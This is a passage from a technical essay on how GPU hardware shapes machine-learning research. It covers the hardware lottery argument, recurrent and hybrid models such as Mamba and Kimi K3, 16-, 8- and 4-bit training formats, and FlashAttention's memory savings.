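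Hooker's main example is the neural network. By the end of the 1980s researchers had both convolutional networks and backpropagation, the algorithm that works out how each weight should change, yet few of them took deep networks seriously until the 2010s. She blames ordinary processors, which exchange data with memory through a narrow channel and are slow at matrix multiplication. Most of the specialised machines of the time, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, were no better, because their designers had built them for languages such as LISP. Those languages suited symbolic AI, a rival approach in which programmers write down explicit rules. GPUs, which companies had developed for graphics, then turned out to be good at multiplying matrices. Hooker cites a 2012 Google experiment that used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats, and a paper from the following year that did the same with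 two cores and four GPUs. (The later system ran on three GPU servers, so her count probably describes just one of them.)

The transformer's attention function was also chosen to suit the hardware. "Attention Is All You Need" compares dot-product attention with additive attention, which uses a small neural network to compare queries and keys. The two have similar theoretical complexity, but dot products are much faster in practice because they can use existing matrix multiplication code. Plain dot products perform worse than additive attention when the keys are long, so the transformer divides them by √d, where d is the key length, to correct the problem.

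Hooker expects specialised chips to make unusual ideas more expensive to try. Capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. Unstructured pruning, which deletes the least important individual weights wherever they are in the network, compresses networks well, but the chips of 2020 could not take advantage of the deleted weights. Hooker predicted that hardware would soon support this kind of pruning. The A100's little-used sparsity feature has not fulfilled that prediction, because it works only with a fixed pattern of zeros.

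Gholami and colleagues point out that graph neural networks, which learn from networks of linked items, are often memory-bound, so they use current chips poorly and are harder to research. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built around transformers could cause researchers to neglect text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several rounds.

The AlexNet team explained the lost decades differently from Hooker. In a 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that deep networks had needed far more labelled data as well as far more computation, and they called the ImageNet dataset "the essential missing ingredient". Faster chips in 1995 would therefore probably not have been enough. Single Lunch's 2024 blog post, *Where will machine learning go after transformers on GPU*, raises a second objection to Hooker's argument. It argues that the growth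 of GPU compute made deep learning's success a matter of time, which would mean that hardware determined only when neural networks succeeded.

The more important objection is that widely useful ideas attract hardware built for them. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), an essay on the history of language research, argues that researchers also shape chips. When they write algorithms for hardware that is not yet common, they create a market for it, which encourages companies to build it. NVIDIA supports this argument, since it added tensor cores five years after AlexNet and later gave up 64-bit units to make room for 4-bit ones. Hooker concedes that investment in chips for neural networks is assured, because neural networks make money.

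However, this mainly helps ideas that have already succeeded on hardware built for something else. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30–80 million, takes two to three years to develop, and pays off only if it is used for more than three years. A company has little reason to take that risk for an unproven design. AlexNet was practical because gaming cards happened to suit it. Capsule networks had no such chip, and it is unknown whether they would have succeeded with one. Hooker acknowledges that such counterfactuals are hard to establish.

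### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

Recurrent networks can be used to test the lottery argument. If they lost to transformers only because GPUs could not train them in parallel, a recurrent network that GPUs can train in parallel should be competitive.

State-space models are recurrent networks of this kind, and the best known is *Mamba* (2023). For each token, Mamba multiplies its old state by one quantity and adds another. Both quantities depend on the token but not on the state, so a GPU can merge two updates before computing the state they apply to. For example, multiplying by 0.9 and adding 2, then multiplying by 0.5 and adding 1, is the same as multiplying by 0.45 and adding 2. In a parallel scan, the GPU merges neighbouring updates in pairs, then merges the pairs, and so on. For a text of 2,048 tokens, 11 rounds give the combined effect of the whole text, and about as many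 more fill in the state at every position. Older recurrent networks pass the state through a nonlinear function at each step, which generally rules out such merging.

Mamba also had to avoid a memory bottleneck. Its state contains several numbers for each number in a token's vector, so writing every intermediate state to HBM would move several times as much data as the layer's inputs contain. Mamba instead keeps the states in the GPU's fast on-chip memory, discards them after use and recomputes them in the backward pass. *Technologies on Effectiveness and Efficiency* (2025), a survey of state-space models, reports that this makes the calculation 20–40 times as fast in practice. If a text is too long for the on-chip memory, the GPU processes it in segments and passes the state from one to the next.

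Mamba can therefore train efficiently only because its design fits the GPU's arithmetic units and memory. This supports Hooker's view that the chip restricts which ideas are practical. It also suggests that researchers can sometimes adapt a poorly suited idea to the chip instead of waiting for a new chip.

### What recurrent layers save in decode and lose in quality

Recurrent layers have an advantage in decoding because their state, unlike a transformer's KV cache, does not grow with the text. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Kimi Delta Attention, a recurrent design from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, keeps one 128 by 128 matrix, or 16,384 numbers, per attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer). An ordinary head that stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each for each token reaches the same size after 64 tokens.

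The saving depends on the length of the text. If three of every four layers in Llama 3 8B were recurrent, an A100 serving one user would decode only about 2.5% faster at 4,000 tokens, because the KV cache is much smaller than the weights at that length. At 128,000 tokens, the cache would shrink from 17.2 GB to 4.3 GB, and the maximum speed would rise from about 60 to about 100 tokens per second. At a million tokens, the full cache would take up 131 GB and not fit on the card, while the reduced one would take up 33 GB and fit alongside the weights.

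aicatnews' *Kimi Linear*, a summary of Moonshot's first paper on the design, reports a 75% smaller KV cache and up to six times the decode throughput at a million tokens. The 75% is what one would expect if three-quarters of the layers no longer need a growing cache. Reading 75% fewer bytes can give at most a fourfold speedup, so the sixfold figure must include other savings.

A recurrent layer's fixed-size state gives it weaker recall than a transformer, which can look up any earlier token exactly. The recurrent layer must discard information as the text grows, so it might lose a phone number from the first page of a long document. Hybrid models reduce this problem by mixing many recurrent layers with a few attention layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) cites earlier work by Waleffe and colleagues, who found that even a small fraction of attention layers closes much of the gap with transformers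 on tasks that depend on recall.

The same paper found that when a hybrid looks something up, its recurrent layers build the query, which specifies what to look for, and its attention layers use the query to retrieve the answer. This matters to developers who make hybrids by converting most layers of a trained transformer into recurrent ones. Removing the wrong recurrent layer afterwards could break the model's ability to look things up, even if every attention layer remained intact.

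Researchers disagree about whether hybrids still lose quality overall. Zhang, You and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, claim that theirs is the first hybrid with linear attention (attention methods with a fixed-size state) to outperform full attention in fair comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. The claim comes from the company that built the model. Researchers also disagree about which efficient layer works best. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) cites an August 2026 paper titled *Sliding-window beats linear attention*. A sliding window lets each token attend only to the most recent part of the text, which also stops the cache from growing.

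### Large hybrid models

The largest open hybrid is Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot released in July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports 2.8 trillion weights, the most of any open model at the time. K3 is a mixture of experts, a model that uses only a few of its sub-networks for each token. According to arxiviq's *Kimi K3*, 104 billion weights are active per token.

According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of K3's 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, and the other 24 use a form of full attention with a compressed KV cache. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, followed in November. It keeps the 69 recurrent Kimi Delta Attention layers but changes the other 24 to sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones. codepointer reports that K3 led the open-weight models when it came out, so recurrent layers do not seem to prevent a model from performing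 near the top.

According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, Moonshot says that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. That figure covers all the changes, including a sparser mixture of experts and better training data, so it does not isolate the effect of the new attention design.

Other developers besides Moonshot have built hybrids. *HydraHead* (2026) cites two from 2026, Olmo Hybrid and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, which combines Mamba layers with a transformer and a mixture of experts. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists Samba, Griffin, Zamba2 and Falcon-H1 among others. NVIDIA's tensor cores suit the transformer well, but decode is memory-bound, so even NVIDIA has a reason to use less ordinary attention in its models.

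K3 also needed a good deal of engineering before GPUs could train it efficiently. Kimi Delta Attention reduces the influence of older tokens by a decay factor at each step. To compute many tokens together as matrix products, the GPU has to divide by the accumulated decay, and the result can overflow a short number format. If the decay is one half per token, the result passes 65,504, the largest value in the standard 16-bit format, after 16 tokens. The earlier Kimi Linear avoided the overflow by handling part of the calculation with a much slower method. According to *Kimi K3: Research Notes & Open-Source Capability Inventory*, a set of third-party notes, Moonshot rewrote the formula for K3, which raised hardware utilisation by an order of magnitude. Moonshot also wrote and published its own GPU code for the new layers.

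## Training with lower-precision numbers

The overflow that Moonshot had to work around in Kimi K3 comes from the way a 16-bit number divides its bits. A floating-point number has one sign bit, a few exponent bits and a few mantissa bits. The exponent gives the number's size as a power of two, and the mantissa gives its digits:

value = ± 1.mantissa × 2^exponent

More exponent bits let a format hold a wider range of sizes, and more mantissa bits narrow the gaps between neighbouring values. FP16, the standard 16-bit format, has 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits, so its largest finite value is 65,504 and the next number it can hold after 1 is about 1.001.

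| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Smallest value above zero | Gap just above 1 | Hardware support in NVIDIA datacenter GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3 × 10³⁸ | 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.0000001 | all generations |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.001 | Pascal (2016) |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3 × 10³⁸ | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.008 | Ampere (2020) |
| FP8, E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.000015 | 0.25 | Hopper (2022) |
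| FP8, E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.002 | 0.125 | Hopper (2022) |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Blackwell (2024) |

Shortening a number format reduces memory use in proportion to the bits removed, but it reduces circuitry mainly by shortening the mantissa. To multiply two numbers, a chip adds their exponents and multiplies their mantissas. A simple multiplier combines every mantissa bit of one number with every mantissa bit of the other, which takes 576 one-bit products for FP32, 121 for FP16, 16 for E4M3 and 4 for FP4, counting the leading 1. The adders that sum the results shrink much less, because the chip keeps the running total in a longer format.

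### Twice the speed, the same idle share

Suppose a B200 multiplies the 10,000 by 10,000 matrix from the earlier example by 100 vectors at once. This takes 20 billion FLOPs, whatever the number format.

| Number width | Peak compute (TFLOP/s) | Bytes moved | Time for data | Time for arithmetic | Share of peak used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2,500 | 204 MB | 25.5 µs | 8 µs | 31% |
| 8-bit | 5,000 | 102 MB | 12.8 µs | 4 µs | 31% |
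| 4-bit | 10,000 | 51 MB | 6.4 µs | 2 µs | 31% |

Halving the width of each number doubles peak compute and halves the bytes to move, so compute time and memory transfer time both halve. The task runs twice as fast, but the tensor cores are still idle 69% of the time.

The idle share grows on newer chips. According to NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), the tensor cores of the B300 generation run 4-bit arithmetic three times as fast as 8-bit. A B300 would finish the 4-bit arithmetic in 1.4 microseconds but need 6.4 microseconds to move the data, so it would reach 22% of its peak arithmetic speed.

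### 16-bit training

Before Pascal, the P100's generation, NVIDIA's GPUs could compute in 16 bits only through software emulation, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. The tensor cores of Volta, the V100's generation, could multiply FP16 matrices and add up the products in FP32. In *Mixed Precision Training* (2017), Narang, Diamos and colleagues at Baidu and NVIDIA showed how to train networks this way without losing accuracy. They had to solve two problems.

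The first problem is that FP16 loses small changes to the weights. If a weight is 1 and the optimiser adds 0.0001, the sum rounds back to 1. A thousand such updates should raise the weight to 1.1 but leave it at 1. The team therefore kept a master copy of the weights in FP32, which the optimiser updates and the GPU rounds to FP16 for each forward and backward pass. When the team updated FP16 weights directly in a Mandarin speech recogniser, the model lost 80% of its accuracy relative to FP32 training, but it lost none with a master copy. The master copy takes extra memory, but the layer outputs take far more and are stored in FP16, so total memory use still fell by roughly half.

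The second problem is that many gradients (the numbers that tell the optimiser how to change each weight) are too small for FP16 and become zero. Narang and colleagues used loss scaling, which multiplies the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, by a constant before the backward pass. By the chain rule, every gradient grows by the same factor, so the software divides the gradients by that constant before updating the weights. A gradient of 10⁻⁸ would become zero in FP16, but scaling by 1,024 makes it about 10⁻⁵, which FP16 can represent. An object detector that diverged in FP16 without loss scaling reached 77.1% average precision with a factor of only 8, compared with 76.9% in FP32.

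A scaling factor that is too large causes overflow, so current software adjusts it during the run. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the software raises the factor after a series of steps without overflow. When an overflow occurs, it skips that update and lowers the factor.

With these methods, AlexNet reached 56.9% accuracy in mixed precision and 56.8% in FP32. ResNet-50, a deeper image network, reached 76.0% and 75.9%. The team kept the arithmetic of some layers, such as normalisation and softmax, in FP32. This did not slow them down because these layers are memory-bound.

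Ampere's tensor cores added support for BF16, which has the same eight exponent bits as FP32 and therefore the same range. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that this range makes loss scaling unnecessary. But BF16 has only seven mantissa bits, which give it a relative precision of about 0.8%, so 32-bit master weights are even more important than with FP16.

NVIDIA ran into this limit while training Nemotron 3 Ultra, a mixture of experts with 550 billion weights, of which 55 billion are active per token. To reduce communication, its engineers had started summing the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32. Two small extra modules that learn to predict tokens further ahead also contribute to those gradients, each with a weighting of 0.05. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), BF16 nearly erased their contributions, and training diverged after about 8 trillion tokens.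 The engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and resumed summing in FP32, which stabilised the run.

### 8-bit training

Neither of the two 8-bit formats, E4M3 and E5M2, has both the range and the precision that training needs. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022), a joint proposal from NVIDIA, Arm and Intel, recommends E4M3 for weights and layer outputs and E5M2 for gradients. According to *Training and inference of large language models using 8-bit floating point* (2023), gradients need the range of five exponent bits, while weights and outputs need at least three mantissa bits. The 2022 proposal also raised E4M3's largest value from 240 to 448 by using most of the bit patterns usually reserved for infinity and invalid results to represent ordinary numbers.

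E4M3 cannot hold very large and very small numbers at once, so the software gives each tensor (a table of numbers, such as one layer's weights) its own scaling factor. If the largest number in a tensor is 0.02, the software multiplies the whole tensor by 22,400 to bring that number to 448, E4M3's maximum, and divides the factor out after the matrix product. If a number is too large, the software clips it to the maximum. FP16 training skips the update when a number overflows, but FP8 overflows too often for that to work.

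Micikevicius and colleagues tested a single setting for all tensors, instead of separate factors, on a trained language model with 1.3 billion weights. This was enough when only the inputs to matrix products were in FP8. When they also converted the residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer, no single setting worked, and perplexity (lower is better) rose from 10.19 to at least 12.59.

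In experiments, FP8 training nearly matched 16-bit training. A GPT-3 model with 22 billion weights reached a perplexity of 7.24 with FP8 and 7.21 with 16 bits. Three-quarters of the way through training, a model with 175 billion weights had reached 6.68 with FP8 and 6.65 with 16 bits. MobileNet v2, a compact image network, had the worst result, losing 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. The experiments simulated FP8 by rounding the inputs and then calculating in 16 bits, so they measured quality but not speed. Hopper's tensor cores later ran FP8 directly, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used them to train its V3 model.

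### 4-bit formats and block scaling

FP4 can represent only fifteen values: zero, and 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 with either sign. One scaling factor for a whole tensor no longer works, because a single large number would make most of the others round to zero. Small blocks of numbers can instead share an exponent, because numbers close together in a tensor tend to have similar exponents, according to *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference* (2026).

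Blackwell's tensor cores support two such formats. In MXFP4, 32 numbers share an 8-bit scaling factor, which must be a power of two. In NVIDIA's NVFP4, 16 numbers share an E4M3 factor, and an FP32 factor scales the whole tensor. If the largest number in a block is 0.3, the ideal factor is 0.05, because 6 × 0.05 = 0.3. NVFP4 can use a factor close to that, so it stores 0.3 almost exactly. MXFP4 has to round the factor up to 0.0625, so 0.3 becomes 4.8 units, which rounds to 4 and is decoded as 0.25. Both formats round a 0.01 in the same block to zero.

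The scale factors also take up space, so NVFP4 uses an average of 4.5 bits per number and MXFP4 uses 4.25, slightly more than half the size of an 8-bit format.

Block scaling alone did not make training stable. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* adds four further measures:

- About 15% of the layers, mostly the last ones, stay in BF16.
- Before the product that computes the weight gradients, the GPU multiplies both inputs by the same random matrix, a random Hadamard transform, to spread out unusually large numbers. An outlier of 16 among fifteen zeros becomes sixteen numbers of size 4. The two transforms cancel in the product.
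- Weights share a factor in blocks of 16 by 16 rather than 1 by 16. The forward pass reads the weight matrix by rows and the backward pass by columns, and square blocks give each weight the same rounded value in both.
- Gradients round at random. A value of 2.2 becomes 2 with a probability of 80% and 3 with a probability of 20%, so the rounding errors average out to zero.

NVIDIA removed these measures one at a time from a partly trained model with 12 billion weights, and the loss got worse each time.

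### Results of 4-bit training

NVIDIA used 4-bit precision to train a 12-billion-weight hybrid of Mamba and transformer layers on 10 trillion tokens. Its loss stayed within 1% of an FP8 model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The 4-bit model did worse on coding, scoring 56.7% to the FP8 model's 59.5%, a gap NVIDIA suspects is noise.

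The choice of 4-bit format also affected the loss. In a comparison on a model with 8 billion weights, the loss was about 1.5% higher than BF16 with NVFP4 and 2.5% higher with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more training tokens to catch up. *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026) found that training became unstable when the weight-gradient products ran in MXFP4, and that adding randomness did not help.

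In 2026 NVIDIA used NVFP4 for much larger models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes one with 120 billion weights, and Nemotron 3 Ultra followed with 550 billion. To check Ultra's quality, the engineers took copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained them in BF16 for another 74 billion tokens. The 4-bit run's loss was less than 0.4% higher on average. This is a weaker test than a separate 16-bit run, because a short stretch of BF16 might not undo all the effects of the earlier 4-bit training.

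Ultra diverged a second time at around 16 trillion tokens, and NVIDIA never found the cause. Switching to BF16 did not stop the divergence, so 4-bit arithmetic was probably not the immediate cause, though it could have contributed earlier. The engineers went back to a checkpoint, began lowering the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) early and ended the run at 20 trillion tokens.

*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) combined NVIDIA's measures with newer ones, including a less noisy way to round gradients without bias. This cut the loss gap by 0.24 percentage points on an 8-billion-weight model and by 0.36 points on a mixture of experts with about 30 billion weights. Repeated runs varied by at most 0.06%, far less than either reduction. Benchmark scores hardly changed, and the only two of twelve differences that were larger than the noise both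 favoured the new recipe.

| Model | Format | Training tokens | Compared with | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion weights | NVFP4 | 10 trillion | FP8 | just over 1.5% at the end |
| 8 billion | MXFP4 | 1 trillion | BF16 | about 2.5% |
| 8 billion | NVFP4 | 1 trillion | BF16 | about 1.5% |
| 8 billion, combined recipe | NVFP4 | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 1.2% |
| 30 billion (3 billion active), combined recipe | NVFP4 | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.81% |
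| 550 billion (55 billion active) | NVFP4 | 20 trillion | BF16 continuations | under 0.4% |

When the same team ran every layer of the 8-billion-weight model in 4 bits, training diverged after about 300 billion tokens. Small tests can miss such failures. The ranking of the recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first.

### What the remaining 16-bit layers cost

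The 15% of layers that stay in BF16 take up a large share of the training time. The B200 generation runs 4-bit products four times as fast as BF16. If each layer has the same amount of arithmetic and matrix products take up all the time, the run takes 0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 4 = 0.36 of the time it would take entirely in BF16, a speedup of 2.8. FP8 already gives a speedup of 2, so going from 8 to 4 bits makes training only about 1.4 times as fast. On the B300 generation, where 4-bit products are six times as fast as BF16, the speedup over BF16 is 3.4.

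The loss gap reduces the gain further. In the MXFP4 comparison, 36% more tokens made up for about one percentage point of loss. At that rate, 4-bit training beats FP8 only if its loss gap is below about 1 point on a B200 or about 1.75 points on a B300. This estimate is rough because it applies one measurement to models of very different sizes and assumes that FP8 has no loss gap. But it suggests that the first 4-bit recipe was barely worthwhile for small models on the B200, and that the smaller gaps of 2026 make a real difference.

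### Precision, model size and training data

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, tried to predict the best precision for a given budget. They trained 465 small language models, with 30 to 220 million weights, at precisions between 3 and 16 bits. Their formula treats a model trained in low precision as if it had fewer weights:

effective weights = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

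Here N is the number of weights, P is the number of bits and γ is a constant fitted to the runs. The formula has a cube because rounding the weights, the layer outputs and the attention calculation each reduce the effective number of weights by a similar factor. Loss depends on the effective number of weights and the number of training tokens in the usual way, so increasing either lowers it.

The compute a training run needs is proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens times the bits of precision. Going from 16 to 8 bits halves the compute per weight and barely reduces the effective number of weights, so the developer can train a larger model with the same compute. At very low precision, the effective number of weights falls faster than the compute. Kumar and colleagues estimate that the best precision is 7–8 bits regardless of the compute budget, and that training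 below 4 bits would require a model more than four times as large to reach the same loss.

The estimated optimum is probably too high for current methods. It comes from integer formats, and in their tests floating-point formats gave a lower loss at the same width. They also rounded only the forward pass and used none of the measures that NVIDIA later found necessary at 4 bits. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives some theoretical support for this. In its simplified model, rounding errors of a fixed size reduce the effective number of weights, while errors proportional to each number do not. Integer rounding is roughly of the first kind and floating-point rounding of the second, though both make the training data less useful.

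Researchers disagree about whether the best precision depends on the compute budget. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) concludes that it rises with the available compute. It also finds that at low precision, more training data makes the model worse past a certain point, which comes later for larger models and smaller blocks. Kumar and colleagues found that the best precision rises with compute only when the developer fixes the model's size in advance.

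They also found a similar limit for models trained in 16 bits and then rounded, which many developers do to speed up decode. The more tokens a model is trained on per weight, the more rounding degrades it, perhaps because its weights hold more information. Past a certain amount of data, extra training makes the rounded model worse. Rounding degrades models less if they were trained in low precision from the start.

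### Why the gains must end

Going from FP32 to FP4 took three halvings, which gave at most an eightfold gain from width alone. Only two more halvings are possible, since they would leave one bit per number, and a 2-bit number can already take at most four values. The savings also shrink as scaling factors take a larger share of the space. With an 8-bit factor for every 16 numbers, a 2-bit format would use 2.5 bits per number, so memory could deliver numbers only 1.8 times as fast as in NVFP4. The researcher Tim Dettmers calls such gains one-off.

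Some of the work still uses more than 4 bits. NVIDIA's recipe keeps attention, normalisation and the embedding layers (which turn tokens into vectors) in BF16 or FP32, and the master weights, accumulated gradients and optimiser data in FP32. With 15% of the layers also in BF16, a run could be at most 6.7 times as fast as one entirely in BF16, even if the other 85% took no time. The B300 already allows a speedup of 3.4 times, so using fewer bits in those 85% could at most double the speed again.

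## FlashAttention and long contexts

FlashAttention, an algorithm from 2022, reduces the share of time that the tensor cores sit idle, which shorter number formats do not. It computes the same result as ordinary attention, apart from rounding, but in an order that moves far fewer bytes to and from the GPU's main memory.

### The table of scores

For a text of N tokens, attention compares queries with keys to produce an N × N table of scores. In the standard implementation, the GPU multiplied the queries by the keys and wrote this table to HBM. It read the table back, applied softmax and wrote a second table of the same size. It then read the second table back and multiplied it by the values.

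For a text of N = 16,384 tokens and one attention head with keys of length 64, the queries take up 2 MB in 16-bit numbers and each N × N table takes up 537 MB. Writing and reading both tables moves 2.1 GB, which takes an 80 GB A100 about 1 millisecond. The two matrix products need 69 billion FLOPs, or 0.2 milliseconds at peak speed, so the GPU can reach at most 21% of its peak. This limit doesn't depend on the length of the text, because the FLOPs and the bytes both grow with N². The arithmetic intensity is half the key length, here 32 FLOPs per byte, which is below the A100's ridge point of 153. Attention was therefore memory-bound even in training, where the products with the weights are usually compute-bound.

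The tables also filled the GPU's memory, because training kept the second one for the backward pass. GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a single text of 16,384 tokens would have needed 77 GB for its tables alone.

### How FlashAttention avoids the table

Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, removed both tables from main memory by computing attention in blocks small enough for the GPU's on-chip memory. The difficulty is the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials in its row and so seems to need the whole row at once. FlashAttention keeps two running numbers per row instead, the highest score so far and the sum of the exponentials so far:

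1. The GPU loads a block of keys and the matching values from HBM into on-chip memory.
2. It loads a block of queries and the partial output for those queries.
3. It multiplies the queries by the keys, which gives a small square of scores.
4. It takes the exponentials of the scores and updates each row's two running numbers.
5. It multiplies the exponentials by the values, adds the result to the partial output and writes that back to HBM.
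6. It discards the scores and moves on to the next block of queries, and after the last of these to the next block of keys and values.

Suppose a row has the scores 2 and 1 in the first block and 4 and 3 in the second. To keep the exponentials from overflowing, the GPU subtracts the highest score so far from each score before exponentiating, so the first block gives a sum of e⁰ + e⁻¹ = 1.368. The second block raises the highest score from 2 to 4, so the GPU multiplies the old sum by e²⁻⁴ = 0.135 to get 0.185, then adds the second block's 1.368 to get 1.553. Taking all four scores together gives the same sum. The GPU scales down the old partial output in the same way.

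In the backward pass, the GPU recomputes each block of scores from the queries and keys instead of reading a stored table. This takes more FLOPs but less time, because the tensor cores can recompute a block faster than the GPU can read it from HBM.

Dao and colleagues credit Rabe and Staats with an earlier algorithm that also computed softmax in blocks to avoid storing the full table, but it ran at about the speed of standard attention or slightly slower. The earlier algorithm was meant to reduce peak memory use, whereas FlashAttention reduces the number of reads and writes.

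### How much traffic it saves

For a sequence of N tokens, keys of length d and an on-chip memory that holds M numbers, standard attention needs on the order of Nd + N² reads and writes to HBM, and FlashAttention needs on the order of N²d² ÷ M. FlashAttention splits the keys into about Nd ÷ M blocks, and for each block the GPU reads all the queries, which are Nd numbers. Multiplying the number of blocks by the numbers read per block gives N²d² ÷ M.

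With 100 KB of on-chip memory, M is about 50,000 numbers in 16-bit format. For the text of 16,384 tokens and keys of length 64, the formulas give about 270 million reads and writes for standard attention and 22 million for FlashAttention, a 12-fold reduction. With keys of length 128, the reduction is only threefold. The formulas leave out constant factors, but the team also measured smaller speedups with the longer keys.

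Dao and colleagues also proved that no exact algorithm can improve on this order of growth for every M between d and Nd. The proof relies on the case where the on-chip memory could hold nearly the whole input, and any algorithm must read its input once. So the proof does not rule out a better algorithm for the much smaller on-chip memories of real GPUs.

### Training speed and longer texts

The FlashAttention paper reports the time for one forward and backward pass of attention on an A100, using the dimensions of GPT-2 medium and a batch of 64 texts of 1,024 tokens each.

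| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | 66.6 billion | 75.2 billion |
| Bytes moved to and from HBM | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Runtime | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic and ran 5.7 times as fast. Moving 40.3 GB takes an A100 at least 20 milliseconds, about half of the standard runtime. (The FLOP counts look too low, because the forward pass alone should take about 275 billion for 64 such texts, so only their ratio is informative.)

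How much FlashAttention sped up a full training run depended on the code it replaced. With FlashAttention, BERT-large, a Google language model that reads texts of up to 512 tokens, reached a set accuracy in 17.4 minutes on eight A100s, compared with 20.0 minutes for the NVIDIA code that held the speed record. Nearly all BERT entries on NVIDIA GPUs already used a hand-written kernel that did most of attention on the chip, so there was less time to save. GPT-2 small reached the same perplexity after 9.5 days of training with the popular Hugging Face library, 4.7 days with NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and 2.7 days with FlashAttention.

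The faster code also made longer texts affordable:

| GPT-2 small | Context (tokens) | Training time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 1,024 | 4.7 days | 18.2 |
| FlashAttention | 1,024 | 2.7 days | 18.2 |
| FlashAttention | 2,048 | 3.0 days | 17.6 |
| FlashAttention | 4,096 | 3.6 days | 17.5 |

Most of the improvement came from the first doubling of the context. Longer inputs helped more on tasks with long documents. A model's score for classifying European Court of Human Rights cases rose from 72.2 with 512 tokens to 80.7 with 8,192, then fell to 79.2 with 16,384.

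In the Path-X test, a model must decide whether a path connects two points in an image of 128 by 128 pixels, which it reads as 16,384 tokens. Earlier transformers had run out of memory or done no better than guessing, which gives 50% accuracy. A transformer with FlashAttention reached 61.4%.

Developers soon trained models on much longer texts. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) described 2,048 tokens as the standard limit and listed three recent models that exceeded it: GPT-4 with 32,000 tokens, MosaicML's MPT with 65,000 and Anthropic's Claude with 100,000. FlashAttention probably contributed to this growth, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not published how GPT-4 and Claude compute attention.

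FlashAttention helps training and prefill much more than decode. During decode, the GPU compares one query with all the keys, which produces a single row of scores, much smaller than the KV cache the GPU has to read. Developers shrink that cache with other changes to attention.

### Fewer FLOPs without more speed

Before FlashAttention, most attempts to speed up attention approximated it to reduce FLOPs. Reformer compares each token only with tokens that a hash function places in the same group, and Linformer compresses the keys and values into a much shorter list. Their FLOPs grow roughly in proportion to the sequence length N instead of N². Many approximate methods still ran no faster than standard attention. Dao and colleagues say this is because the designers neglected memory traffic.

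The team timed a forward and backward pass of several methods on a 40 GB A100, in milliseconds:

| Method | 512 tokens | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention (PyTorch) | 2.35 | 8.29 | 124 | out of memory |
| Reformer | 14.6 | 28.7 | 116 | out of memory |
| Linformer | 1.55 | 1.60 | 8.04 | 30.9 |
| FlashAttention | 0.95 | 2.55 | 37.5 | 587 |
| Block-sparse FlashAttention | 0.45 | 0.89 | 4.12 | 16.6 |

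At 512 tokens, Reformer took six times as long as the exact attention it was meant to speed up, and it matched exact attention's speed only at about 4,096 tokens. Linformer became faster than FlashAttention between 512 and 1,024 tokens and was 19 times as fast at 16,384. FLOP counts therefore predict speed poorly for short texts and better for long ones, where the N² growth dominates. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) likewise notes that FlashAttention's compute and memory traffic still grow quadratically and that only the constant is smaller.

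Linformer also lost accuracy. On Long Range Arena, a set of tasks with 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, it trained 2.5 times as fast as a standard transformer but averaged 54.9% accuracy, compared with the transformer's 59.3%. FlashAttention was 2.4 times as fast as the standard transformer and averaged 59.8%. At the lengths most developers trained on in 2022, approximate attention therefore offered little advantage. In 2023 Dao wrote that, as far as he knew, most large training runs still used standard attention. Forms of attention that need less computation have returned in models built for very long texts, such as Kimi K3.

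Block-sparse FlashAttention, in the last row of the table, combines the two approaches. It skips most of the blocks in a fixed pattern, which reduces both FLOPs and memory traffic. It was the only method that let the team reach 65,536 tokens on Path-256, a larger version of Path-X, where it scored 63.1%.

### New code for each GPU generation

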